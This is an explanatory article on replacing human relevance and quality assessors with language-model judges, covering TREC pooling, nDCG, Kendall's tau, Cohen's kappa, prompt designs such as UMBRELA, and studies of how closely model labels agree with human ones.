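# Language models in place of human judges of relevance and quality

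## What do human judges of relevance and quality do, and how is agreement with them measured?

Relevance and quality judgments are decisions about texts, such as whether a document answers a search query, whether a summary is good, or which of two answers is more helpful. The people who make them, called assessors, follow written instructions. Builders of search engines, summarisers and chatbots collect thousands of these judgments to find out how well their systems work and to train them. Since about 2023, large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write text) have taken over a growing share of this work. A language model used this way is called a model judge. Researchers usually check a model judge by having it label material that assessors have already labelled and measuring how closely the two agree.

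### Three judgments and no formula

The relevance label a page receives depends on the assessor's instructions as well as on the page. In an example from *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, someone searches for "do lemons cure cancer?" and one of the results recommends lemons as a cancer treatment. Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) argue that an assessor should mark this page not relevant, although it is on topic, because its claim is unlikely to be true. An assessor whose instructions mention only the topic would mark it relevant.

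The collection of rated news summaries in *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) includes a machine-written summary of a story about a guard at Buckingham Palace who slipped on a manhole cover while a tourist filmed him. The summary reads smoothly and covers the main event, but it also states that "the entire incident was caught on a manhole cover". Whether it is a good summary depends on how much weight a reader gives to that one absurd sentence.

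People mostly judge helpfulness by choosing between two candidates. For example, a user asks for a website, two anonymous AI models each build one, and the user tries both and votes. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) released 6,858 such votes, keeping only those from people who spent one to ten minutes with the sites.

Nobody has a formula for judging relevance or quality. For relevance, this is nearly a matter of logic, because a program that could correctly decide whether any document answers any query would already be a perfect search engine. It could check every document in the collection and return the ones it accepted. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021), the overview of a search evaluation on COVID-19 papers, makes this point in passing. Soboroff (2024), who runs search evaluations at NIST, the US standards institute, goes further in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance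 Judgments*. He treats an assessor's label and a search engine's ranking both as predictions of relevance, though the assessor's is much better informed.

For years, the standard formula for scoring summaries was ROUGE, which counts the word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. A good summary gets a low score if it uses different words. The references are also often poor. The experts in *SummEval* gave the reference summaries of a much-used news dataset 3.26 out of 5 for coherence, and gave 4.18 to the output of BART, a language model from 2019. Many of the references were bullet points that the makers of the dataset had strung together. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found that their assessors preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference summary.

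Written guidelines for judging helpfulness include criteria that a formula would fail to apply. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a large public set of human preferences, had annotators consider whether code came with sufficient comments to be readable. Someone has to read the code to judge whether the comments are sufficient.

Human judgements are used to test systems and to train them. With a fixed set of labels, a developer can score a new search engine overnight without collecting more judgements. For training, Stiennon and colleagues collected over 64,000 comparisons between summaries and used them to train a summariser towards what their assessors preferred. Wrong labels shift test scores and, when used in training, push the system towards the wrong behaviour.

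### Test collections and pooling

Search has the oldest and most elaborate methods for collecting judgments. Its basic tool is the test collection, which consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of search needs called topics, and labels recording which documents answer which topics. The best-known collections come from TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, which NIST has run every year since 1991. The person who invents a topic writes out the need at length and later judges the documents for it.

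Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, give the figures for TREC-8, the 1999 round. The collection held about 525,000 newspaper and government documents and 50 topics. Judging every document for every topic would have meant 26 million decisions, so NIST used a shortcut called pooling. It works like this:

1. Each participating group runs its search engine on all the topics and sends in one or more runs, a run being one system's ranked results for the whole set. TREC-8 received 129 runs from 41 groups.
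2. The organisers take some of the runs (71 in this case), cut each one off at a fixed depth (the top 100 documents per topic), and merge what is left into one pool per topic, without duplicates.
3. The assessor for the topic reads the pool, with no knowledge of which system found which document, and labels everything in it. In TREC-8 a document was relevant if any part of it was.

The pools averaged about 1,740 documents each. They would have held 7,100 if no two runs had overlapped, but the systems often retrieved the same documents. In total, the assessors judged 86,830 documents, a third of one percent of the 26 million.

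Every document outside the pool counts as not relevant. Many researchers came to doubt this assumption once search engines began to use neural networks, because a new kind of system might find good documents that no system of 1999 had found, and get no credit for them. Voorhees and colleagues tested this by building new pools from five new runs, three of them by neural models, and 52 old runs that had never contributed to a pool. Assessors then judged the 3,842 documents that nobody had judged before. Only 158 were relevant, and adding them barely changed the order of the systems. This is good evidence for TREC-8, which had deep pools and a diverse set of runs, including some that people had improved by hand. It is weaker evidence for collections with shallower pools, and the researchers also warn that pooling cannot keep up with document sets of unlimited size unless the judging budget grows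 too.

TREC-8 labels were yes or no, but many later collections use grades, often from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (a full answer), so that a test can separate an excellent result from a passable one. The *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025) describes a pilot task on technical documents in which assessors sorted documents into "very valuable", "somewhat valuable" and the rest. The organisers pooled only the top 35 documents of each run and asked assessors to spend at most ten hours. They also dropped topics with fewer than three relevant documents and topics where more than a fifth of the pool was valuable, since both extremes make it hard to tell systems apart.

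Human judging is expensive. Faggioli and colleagues estimate that the TREC-8 judging took more than 700 assessor hours and cost about 15,000 US dollars, or about 30 seconds and 17 cents per document. At that pace, the full 26 million decisions would have taken one person about a century of full-time work. According to Soboroff, a typical TREC task today takes six contractors two to four weeks, and someone also has to train and supervise them and write the software. Universities pay on a similar scale. *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (2022) reports that 24 computer science students worked around 60 hours each and were paid 1,737,600 yen in total.

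### Ratings and preferences

Summaries have no equivalent of the pool. Assessors read the source article and score each summary, usually on four criteria, each from 1 to 5. Fabbri and colleagues collected such scores for summaries of 100 articles by 16 summarisation systems. Three experts and five crowd workers rated each summary, giving 12,800 sets of ratings. Two of the summaries of the palace guard story show the kinds of difference the criteria capture. One is the summary with the manhole cover, and the other is factually sound but breaks down into "caught on camera camera camera".

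| Criterion | What the assessor looks at | "Manhole" summary, expert average | "Camera" summary, expert average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Whether the sentences build into an organised whole | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Consistency | Whether every statement follows from the source | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Fluency | Whether each sentence is grammatical and clean | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| Relevance | Whether the summary has the important content and nothing else | 3.7 | 4.3 |

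Relevance in this scheme is judged against the article's main points, not against a query as in search. The crowd workers gave both summaries between 2.8 and 4.0 on every criterion, so the two faults barely show in their scores. Keeping four criteria apart is hard, and *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, kept only coherence and consistency after its annotators showed almost no agreement on the full set.

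In pairwise judgment, the assessor sees two candidates and picks the better one, so nobody has to define the points on a rating scale. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) sets fairly strict guidelines for comparing long research reports written by AI systems. Annotators must choose report 1 or report 2, with no ties, and give the main reason in one to three sentences. At least three people judge each pair, and the majority decides. They should spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair, and the organisers flag any judgment made in under three minutes and have it redone. One label therefore takes at least half an hour of human time, compared with half a minute per document in TREC-8. *HelpSteer3-Preference* likewise required three to five independent annotators for each sample.

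Such a simple judgement does not record whether both answers were excellent or both useless, or why the assessor preferred one. Length is a commonly suspected reason. The summariser that Stiennon and colleagues trained on preferences learned to write longer summaries. When they corrected for length, its lead over the human-written references shrank by about 5%, though assessors still preferred it roughly 65% of the time.

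### Scoring a ranking: nDCG

To turn relevance labels into a score for a search engine, researchers often use nDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain. It is high when a system puts highly relevant documents near the top. With g₁ as the label of the document in first place, g₂ as the label of the next one, and so on down to a cut-off rank k:

DCG@k = g₁/log₂(2) + g₂/log₂(3) + … + gₖ/log₂(k+1)

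nDCG@k = DCG@k of the system's order ÷ DCG@k of the best possible order

The logarithm reduces the weight of lower-ranked documents, so a document in first place counts in full and one in third place counts half. Suppose a query has three relevant documents, with labels 3, 2 and 1, and a system's top three results carry the labels 2, 0 and 3. Its DCG is 2 + 0 + 3/2 = 3.5. The best order would give 3 + 2/1.585 + 1/2, or about 4.76, so nDCG@3 is 0.74. If the system had swapped its first and third documents, it would have scored 0.84. Some implementations use 2ᵍ − 1 in place of the label g, which gives high labels more weight relative to low ones; the first ranking then scores 0.69. A system's overall score is its average nDCG over all the queries.

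The cut-off of a measure has to match the depth of the pool. *NeuCLIRBench* (2025), a test collection for search across languages, uses nDCG@20 as its main measure, and its pools contain at least the top 20 documents of every participating run, so every document that counts towards a participant's score has a label. A later system may return unjudged documents in its top 20, and each of these counts as a zero.

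### Comparing two orderings: Kendall's tau

Scores put systems in an order. If an assessor's labels produce one order and a model judge's labels another, Kendall's tau measures how alike the two are. Go through every pair of systems and call the pair concordant if both orders agree on which of the two is better, discordant if they disagree. With C concordant and D discordant pairs, and no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

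Tau (τ) is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly reversed ones, and around 0 for unrelated ones. For example, the assessor's labels might rank five systems A, B, C, D, E, while the model's labels rank them B, A, C, E, D. Of the ten pairs of systems, two are swapped (A with B, D with E) and eight keep their order, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

Without ties, C + D is the number of pairs, N, so τ = (N − 2D)/N = 1 − 2D/N, and the share of swapped pairs, D/N, is (1 − τ)/2. In the example that is (1 − 0.6)/2 = 0.2, or two pairs in ten. A tau of 0.9 means that one pair in twenty has changed places. When Voorhees and colleagues added their new judgments to TREC-8 and ranked 134 runs again, tau between the old and new orders was 0.993 on one standard measure, which is about 30 swaps among 8,911 pairs. In *SummEval*, ROUGE-L, a common variant of ROUGE, had a tau of 0.07 with the experts' coherence ratings,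 which means it ordered about 46% of the pairs wrongly, hardly better than chance. The best formula for coherence in that comparison reached 0.40, which means it ordered three pairs in ten wrongly.

Tau has known weaknesses. With five systems, a single swap moves it by 0.2. It counts a swap between two nearly equal systems the same as a swap between a good system and a bad one, and it gives the top of the ranking no special weight. If the model's labels had produced B, C, A, D, E, tau would again be 0.6, even though the best system had dropped to third place. This can happen in practice. In a 2001 experiment that Soboroff retells, he and his colleagues labelled documents in the TREC pools relevant at random, and the best systems looked like the worst. Random picks tend to land on documents that many systems found, and the best systems had found documents that the others missed. For this reason,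 some researchers use versions of tau that give more weight to the top of the ranking.

### Comparing two sets of labels: Cohen's kappa

Tau measures agreement only at the level of systems. The obvious first measure of label-by-label agreement between a model judge and an assessor is the percentage of cases on which they agree, but it can be very misleading. Of the 3,842 documents that Voorhees and colleagues had judged, 158 were relevant, so a program that marked every document "not relevant" would have agreed with the assessors 96% of the time.

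Cohen's kappa corrects for this by taking away the agreement that two judges would reach by chance if each kept to their own overall rate of saying "relevant":

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose an assessor marks 30 of 100 passages relevant, a model marks 45, and 25 passages are on both lists. Then 5 passages were marked relevant only by the assessor, 20 only by the model, and 50 by neither. The two agree on 25 + 50 = 75 passages, so observed agreement is 75%. By chance, both would say "relevant" in 0.30 × 0.45 = 13.5% of cases and "not relevant" in 0.70 × 0.55 = 38.5%, so chance agreement is 52%. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.48, which means their agreement is a little under halfway from chance to perfect. The program that always says "not relevant" gets a kappa of 0.

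Kappa can also be computed for pairwise choices. The assessors whom Stiennon and colleagues hired agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons (the researchers agreed with each other on 73%). If each side picks each position half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and 77% agreement gives a kappa of 0.54. For graded labels, plain kappa treats a 3 against a 2 as just as bad as a 3 against a 0, so some researchers use a weighted version that penalizes small differences less.

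### Single items and whole systems

Kappa and tau can differ greatly for the same judge. Kappa measures item-level agreement, which is agreement on single documents or texts, while tau measures system-level agreement, which is agreement on which system is better on average. System-level agreement can be perfect even when item-level agreement is mediocre, because errors that affect all systems equally cancel out when the systems' averages are compared.

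In a hypothetical example, three search engines each return 100 passages. A model judge misses one in five of the passages that an assessor calls relevant and wrongly accepts one in five of the rest.

| System | Relevant, by the assessor | Missed by the model | Wrongly accepted by the model | Relevant, by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 12 | 8 | 56 |
| Y | 40 | 8 | 12 | 44 |
| Z | 20 | 4 | 16 | 32 |

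The model is wrong on 60 of the 300 passages, so item-level agreement is 80%, and kappa is about 0.59. It still ranks the systems in the same order as the assessor, so tau is 1. The gaps between the systems have shrunk from 20 passages to 12, which makes it harder to tell which of two similar systems is better, but someone who saw only the ranking would not notice a problem.

Human assessors can also disagree on individual judgments and still produce similar rankings of systems. A well-known TREC experiment, outlined in slides from NIST, ranked systems using three independent sets of judgments for each of 48 topics. The assessors differed on what was relevant, but the order of the systems remained stable. Fabbri and colleagues cite a similar finding for summarization, where inconsistent annotation changed the ranking of individual summaries but not the ranking of systems. Faggioli and colleagues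 cite earlier work in which automatic labels matched human ones poorly but produced comparable leaderboards.

How much noise in individual labels matters depends on how the labels are used. A developer who only wants to know which of two search engines is better can tolerate a good deal of it, because averaging over many labels reduces its effect. Someone who uses each label by itself, for example to decide whether to show a particular passage to a particular user, does not get this benefit.

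The errors also need to affect the systems about equally to cancel out. Suppose the model judge is biased towards the style of passage that system Y returns, and wrongly accepts half of Y's irrelevant passages, 30 instead of 12. It now counts 62 relevant passages for Y and 56 for X, so it wrongly ranks Y above X. Item-level agreement falls only from 80% to 74%, but tau falls from 1 to 0.33.

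## How does a language model produce a relevance label, a score or a preference?

A model judge is usually a general-purpose language model given a prompt that contains written instructions, the query and the passage. The model continues this text one token at a time (a token is a word, part of a word or a digit). At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A small program then finds the grade in the continuation and stores it as the label.

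### One passage through the UMBRELA prompt

The Bing search engine has used language models alongside expert human labellers for most of its offline quality measurements since late 2022, according to Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*. Bing's researchers published their method but no reusable software. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *UMBRELA*, rebuilt it with OpenAI's GPT-4o and released the code. Their prompt has five parts:

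1. **The scale.** The model must give a whole number from 0 to 3. A 0 means that the passage has nothing to do with the query, and a 1 that it seems related but does not answer it. A 2 means that it has some answer, perhaps an unclear one or one buried in other material. A 3 means that it is devoted to the query and contains the exact answer.
2. **A note on focus.** Only a passage entirely about the topic deserves a 3. One with something very important plus extra material gets a 2.
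3. **The query and the passage.**
4. **The steps.** The model should consider what the searcher is after, measure how well the passage matches that intent, measure how trustworthy the passage is, and weigh these against each other.
5. **The output.** The model must write the final number and no reasoning.

The grade definitions are almost word for word the ones that NIST gave its human assessors for the same passages.

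Suppose the query is "how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk", and the passage comes from a farm's website: "Our hens lay from March to October, and we sell the eggs at the gate. They are also good scrambled. For a soft yolk, boil them for six minutes. In summer we have honey too." The third sentence gives the exact answer, and six minutes is believable. The searcher doesn't need the other three sentences, so the instructions lead to a 2. The third sentence alone would deserve a 3, and the passage without it would deserve a 1.

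If the passage said "forty minutes" instead of "six minutes", it would match the intent just as well, but nobody should trust it. The grade definitions don't mention truth, and the prompt lets the model decide how much weight to give trustworthiness, so a 2 and a 0 would both be defensible. The assessor of the page on lemons and cancer faced the same ambiguity. Since the model writes only the final number, nobody can check afterwards whether trustworthiness affected it.

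Small changes of wording also move the boundaries. For the TREC 2024 evaluation, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues used a revised prompt without the note on focus, in which a 3 requires only "a partial or complete answer". A passage entirely about soft-boiled eggs that says only that they need less time than hard-boiled ones would get a 2 from the first version and could get a 3 from the second. NIST's assessors worked with the revised definitions that year too, so the comparison between model and assessor stayed fair, but labels from the two versions of UMBRELA do not mean quite the same thing. (With either version, the labels rank search systems much as assessors' labels do, while agreement on single passages is considerably weaker.)

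### One at a time, in pairs or all at once

UMBRELA is a pointwise judge, meaning each prompt contains one passage. A pairwise judge compares two texts and picks the better one, and a listwise judge ranks a whole set. In TREC 2024, the pools for the fully manual topics averaged 332 passages. A pool of that size takes 332 prompts to judge pointwise, while comparing every pair once would take 54,946.

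| Design | Output | Prompts for n texts | Prompts for 332 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | A grade for each text | n | 332 |
| Pairwise, one order | A winner for each pair | n(n − 1)/2 | 54,946 |
| Pairwise, both orders | A winner or a tie for each pair | n(n − 1) | 109,892 |
| Listwise | One ordering | 1, if all the texts fit | 1 |

A model's choice can depend on which text comes first, so each pair is judged in both orders. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, count a win only if the model picks the same passage both times, and otherwise record a tie. They sample pairs rather than judging all of them, which takes fewer than seven comparisons per passage, or about 2,300 for a pool of 332. A passage's score is the number of comparisons it wins. Counting wins also resolves cycles. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each passage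 has one win and the three tie.

The extra prompts improve agreement with assessors on individual passages. Arabzadeh and Clarke took passages that assessors had graded differently and checked whether GPT-4o put them in the same order. The pairwise judge placed the best passages above the non-relevant ones in 91% of cases, against 79% for UMBRELA, partly because a judge with few grades often gives two passages the same one. When the best passages were compared with merely acceptable ones, a yes-or-no judge gave both the same label 77% of the time. The pairwise judge had no advantage in ranking whole search systems, where UMBRELA's Kendall's tau with the official ranking was 0.01 to 0.07 higher on all three TREC collections tested. On this evidence, someone comparing search engines has little reason to use pairwise judging.

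Listwise judging needs far fewer prompts than pairwise judging. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o order six chatbot answers to the same question. When the model wrote the list directly, it ordered about 87% of the pairs as the human judges had. Pairwise judging reached a similar figure but would need 30 prompts to compare every pair of the six answers in both orders. However, writing the list directly was the method most sensitive to the order in which the answers appeared. A list, like a set of pairwise winners, also lacks the grades that nDCG needs.

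*Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) describes a compromise between direct scoring and pairwise comparison for judging summaries. A model first writes five example summaries of the article, one for each score from 1 to 5. The judge then compares the new summary with each example and answers "better", "worse" or "similar". Beating example i adds i points and losing to it subtracts i, with each outcome weighted by the probability the model gives it. A summary that clearly beats examples 1 and 2, resembles 3 and loses to 4 and 5 scores 1 + 2 − 4 − 5 = −6. Each new summary takes five comparisons, so the total grows in proportion to the number of summaries.

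### Reading a score from the probabilities

A pointwise judge that writes whole numbers produces many ties. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, noticed this when they had GPT models rate summaries from 1 to 5. One digit, such as 3, often dominated, and the models mostly wrote whole numbers even when the prompt called for decimals. The researchers' remedy was to use the probabilities of all the possible grades, instead of only the grade that the model writes:

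score = Σ p(s) × s

Here s runs over the grades on the scale, and p(s) is the model's probability for grade s. Suppose a model judge gives two passages these probabilities on the 0 to 3 scale:

| Passage | p(0) | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | Most likely grade | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 2 | 2.10 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 2 | 1.50 |

For passage A the sum is 0.15 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 = 2.10. A judge that writes its most likely grade would give both passages a 2, although the next most likely grade was 3 for A and 1 for B.

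Wang and colleagues compared the weighted score with the most likely grade on test cases that each consist of a question, a better answer and a worse one. The judge scores both answers, and a tie counts as half a point. Across four judge models and several prompt designs, the weighted score beat the most likely grade in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 9, the weighted score raised accuracy on RewardBench, one of the two datasets, from 84% to 88%. Nearly all of this gain came from ties. The most likely grades tied in 17% of cases, and in those the weighted score picked the better answer 72% of the time, compared with 50% credit for a tie. That difference adds 0.17 × 22, or about 3.7 of the 4 percentage points.

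A finer scale is a poor substitute for the weighted score. When Wang and colleagues extended the scale to 99 points, GPT-4o's most likely grades tied in 20% of cases, slightly more often than before. The weighted score also works on long scales. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o rates answers from 0 to 100, and a 60% probability of 30 and a 40% probability of 40 give a score of 34.

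Probabilities also help when a pairwise judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers. Suppose the model prefers answer A with probability 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other. Arabzadeh and Clarke's rule makes this a tie, but the average is 0.65, which favours A. Wang and colleagues found that averaging the probabilities before deciding raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from 57% to 73% in one setting where the model could also declare a tie.

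The method requires the probabilities, which some providers withhold. GPT-4 did not return them in 2023, so Liu and colleagues ran each prompt 20 times with random sampling and averaged the grades. The average approximates the same score but requires 20 outputs instead of one.

### Splitting the judgment into parts

Farzi and Dietz (2025) observe in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* that many relevance judges rely on one hand-written prompt and one label. A single label does not show which parts of a request a passage satisfies. Alternatively, the model can answer several narrower questions, and a rule can combine the answers.

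One such rule counts. The 2025 TREC track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which systems search for documents and write an answer from them, used long requests with many parts. One request asks about the effect of sport on society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and about how equipment, training and mindset shape athletes and the popularity of sports. Language models split it into simple parts, nine in this case, and people reviewed the list. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, give the scale for passages:

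| Label | What the passage covers |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing related to the request |
| 1 | Related material, but no specific part of the request |
| 2 | One part |
| 3 | Two or three parts |
| 4 | Four or more parts |

A passage on sport as a mirror of society covers one of the nine parts and gets a 2. Another, on scholarships, racial integration and big business, covers about four and gets a 4. Counting the parts makes the label easier to check, but 4 is the highest label, so a passage that covers all nine also gets a 4.

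The models' prompt adds that merely mentioning a part does not count, and that the model should take off one level for some irrelevant material and two for a lot. The five-level scale has no such deduction. The passage on sport as a mirror of society ends with an advertisement for an essay-writing service, so a model that followed the prompt exactly might lower its 2 to a 1. The model also does the counting and subtracting itself and returns only the final number, so an arithmetic error would not be visible in the output.

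In other methods, a program calculates the score from the model's judgments. With Exam, one of the methods that Arabzadeh and Clarke compared, the model first writes ten questions from the query alone and then checks which of them a passage answers. A passage that answers four of the ten gets a score of 0.4. In a graded version, the model rates the passage from 1 to 5 on each question, and the program takes either the highest rating or the mean. A passage rated 5 on one question and 1 on the other nine gets a 5 if the program takes the highest rating, but only 1.4 if it takes the mean.

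AutoNuggetizer works with nuggets, single pieces of information that a good answer should contain. The model extracts them from documents already judged relevant, merges duplicates, and marks each nugget as vital or merely "okay". It then decides whether a text supports each one fully, partly or not at all. The TREC 2025 overview shows five nuggets for the sports request and one system's result on them:

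| Nugget, shortened | Importance | Support in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Athletes' pay is unequal and controversial | Vital | Full |
| International events foster national pride | Vital | Partial |
| Business interests shape pay and media rights | Vital | Partial |
| Sport builds community identity | Okay | Full |
| Leagues profit most from broadcasting, sponsors and merchandise | Okay | None |

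If partial support counts as half a point, the answer scores 3 out of 5 (0.60) on all nuggets and 2 out of 3 (0.67) on the vital ones. The track adopted a stricter rule that counts only vital nuggets with full support, and under that rule the answer scores 1 out of 3. The model's decisions are the same under both rules, so a nugget score means little unless the scoring rule is reported with it.

The list of nuggets also limits the result. Exam can test only for points that the model has learned are important, and AutoNuggetizer misses anything that isn't in the relevant documents. In Arabzadeh and Clarke's comparison, nugget methods did well on some collections and poorly on others.

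Written criteria have a mixed record too. In *TRUE*, Dewan, Liu and Shah (2025) had one of OpenAI's reasoning models study labelled examples and write rules for each grade under five headings: intent, coverage, specificity, accuracy and usefulness. A Llama model then applied the rules. On their newest test set, the 70-billion-parameter Llama's ranking of systems had a tau of 0.85 with the assessors' ranking, against 0.95 for the UMBRELA prompt. Splitting a judgment has not yet reliably improved agreement, and the main reason to do it is that people can inspect the parts and argue with them.

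### Reasoning before the verdict

A model's written reasoning can influence its verdict only if the reasoning comes first, because the model generates each word from the text before it. The UMBRELA prompt lists steps for the model to follow, with an instruction not to write them out. The evaluation steps in *G-EVAL* are general instructions that the model writes once for each criterion, before it sees any summary.

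Wang and colleagues tested the effect of having the model reason about the case at hand in a brief explanation before its judgment. This narrowed the spread of probabilities. For GPT-4o's scores on a scale of 1 to 9, the average standard deviation fell from about 0.8 of a grade to 0.3. They think the explanation settles on one line of argument and so removes the initial uncertainty that the weighted score would have used. Where the judge gave scores, weighted judgments were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. Small models that had to name a winner outright often needed the reasoning. Without it, the accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained for judging, fell from 75% to 33% on one dataset.

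By contrast, Dewan and colleagues found that on their newest test set, reasoning through the five headings raised tau from 0.56 to 0.70 for a small Llama model and made almost no difference for the large one. On an older set, it made the small model slightly worse. The two studies used different prompts, and one measured agreement on pairs of answers while the other measured agreement on rankings of systems, so neither refutes the other. Wang and colleagues tried only one reasoning prompt for each design, on models from 2024 or earlier that had no training in long reasoning. Their result is a good reason not to add "explain first" to a scoring prompt by habit, but it is weak evidence about newer models that reason at length by default.

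### A reranker as the judge

Search engines already contain models that predict relevance. A reranker takes the first list of results, scores each document against the query and sorts the list again. Soboroff argues that labels and rankings are both predictions of relevance. If so, a reranker could also do the judging, and *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight rerankers as judges.

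The reranker monoT5 is trained to output "true" or "false" for a query and a document, and its probability of "true" is normally used as the ranking score. To turn it into a judge, Meng and colleagues either take the word as the label or call a document relevant if the score reaches a threshold. With a threshold of one half, both methods give the same labels. RankLLaMA produces an unbounded number instead of a word, so it always needs a threshold. The labels are only relevant or not relevant, without grades.

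These judges, the smallest of which has only 220 million parameters, did better than UMBRELA in roughly 40 to 50% of comparisons. However, they favour rankings made by their own model. Rank1, which writes out reasoning before "true" or "false", was generally the best of them. On the 2022 collection, its 7-billion-parameter version had a kappa of 0.43 with the assessors, against 0.42 for UMBRELA and 0.28 for the largest monoT5. Rank1 differs from monoT5 in more than its reasoning, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

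Thresholds were the weak point of the other rerankers. Meng and colleagues chose each threshold on one year's human labels and applied it to another year's documents. For the larger RankLLaMA, the best threshold on one measure was about 5 in 2022 and about 0 in 2023, so a threshold that suited one year was badly wrong for the other. Rank1's scores are close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold between them changes few labels.

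## Do model relevance labels rank search systems as human labels do?

Since 2023, several groups have had both human assessors and a language model label the same search results, then compared how the two sets of labels rank the search systems. The rankings agree well across all the systems tested, usually with a Kendall's tau of around 0.9. They agree much less on the order of the best few systems, and researchers dispute how much that matters.

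### Two early tests

Faggioli and colleagues ran a pilot with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in February 2023. They used 63 runs from the 2021 Deep Learning track at TREC, in which systems rank short web passages for questions. Human assessors had made 10,828 judgments for 53 of the questions, on a four-grade scale. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the same passages in a prompt with five graded examples. This cost 111.90 US dollars, or about one cent per label, compared with 25 cents per human label in a similar project. GPT-3.5's training data ended before TREC released the collection, so the model could not have memorised the labels, and none of the 63 runs used GPT-3.5.

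In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) report a tau of 0.86 between the rankings of runs under model labels and human labels, using nDCG@10. This means the two rankings order about 137 of the 1,953 pairs of runs differently. The same run came first in both.

GPT-3.5 and the human assessors agreed poorly on single passages. With the grades reduced to relevant and not relevant, kappa was 0.26, compared with 0.52 between two groups of human assessors in a similar experiment. GPT-3.5 labelled as relevant only 1,433 of the 3,427 passages that the assessors did. A standard significance test also found differences in nDCG@10 between fewer pairs of runs with the model's labels (69%) than with human labels (74%). Faggioli and colleagues advised against dropping human assessors, because nobody had shown that a model's judgments did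 not differ systematically from those of real users.

Microsoft had already switched to model labels for much of its own work. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company chose and tested the model judge behind Bing's quality measurements. The researchers treated searchers' own judgments as correct. Employees, contractors and members of the public marked results of their own searches as good, neutral or bad, at or close to the time they needed the information. The researchers formed about 2.5 million pairs of a better and a worse result from these marks, covering about ten languages and fifty countries. They measured the accuracy of a labeller, human or model, by how often it scored the better result higher.

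| Labeller | Accuracy, compared with typical crowd workers | Cost | Labels per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 8 times | 1/100 |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 times | 1/15 |
| Typical crowd workers | (baseline) | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 | 10 times |

On these figures, the model predicted what searchers wanted better than Microsoft's own staff did, at less than a hundredth of the cost. This is a stronger claim than agreement with assessors, because an assessor who disagrees with the searcher is wrong. It is also hard to check because the data and the winning prompt are private. Microsoft selected the prompt for its match with searchers' feedback, and the researchers say the comparison depends on the company's particular contracts and training. The human labellers in the table were judging strangers' searches, whereas TREC assessors usually judge their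 own topics, which makes them more like searchers than crowd workers.

Thomas and colleagues also tested prompts on public data, the Robust track of TREC 2004. They drew 3,000 documents, 1,000 from each relevance grade, and tried 32 prompts that combined five optional features. Kappa with the assessors, again on relevant versus not relevant, ranged from 0.20 to 0.64. Asking the model to rate topicality and trustworthiness before the overall grade raised kappa by 0.21 on average, while telling the model that it was a search quality rater lowered kappa by 0.04. The researchers then reworded the best prompt in 42 ways without changing its meaning. Kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, and they saw no reason why some wordings did better than others. A single published kappa for "GPT-4 as a judge" therefore depends heavily on the prompt and its exact wording. Choosing a wording by trial is fairly safe,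 though. In 989 of 1,000 random splits of the documents, the wording that did best on one half beat the original on the other half.

To compare rankings, the researchers used the model to label every document that TREC had judged and that any of the 110 runs from 2004 had returned in its top 100. Tau between the resulting ranking and the official one was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the measure, and the same three runs ranked highest under every measure. The labels were worse at identifying the queries on which systems fail, another common use of a test collection. When the researchers ranked the 250 queries by difficulty, tau was only 0.42 to 0.44, partly because many queries have nearly equal scores and small errors easily reorder them.

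For comparison, Thomas and colleagues cite a tau of 0.94 between rankings made with two sets of human labels, on a different collection with fewer runs. Since rankings based on human labels differ from each other, no one should expect a model's labels to reproduce a human-based ranking perfectly.

### Four ways of labelling at TREC 2024

The 2004 labels had been public for almost twenty years when Microsoft tested GPT-4 on them, so they could have been in its training data, although Thomas and colleagues found that the model could not reproduce them above chance without their prompts. The TREC 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation gave researchers a chance to rule out earlier exposure to the labels and to test the model judge during a real evaluation. Upadhyay and colleagues report the results for the track's search task. Soboroff, who had argued against model judgments in print the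 same year, is a co-author.

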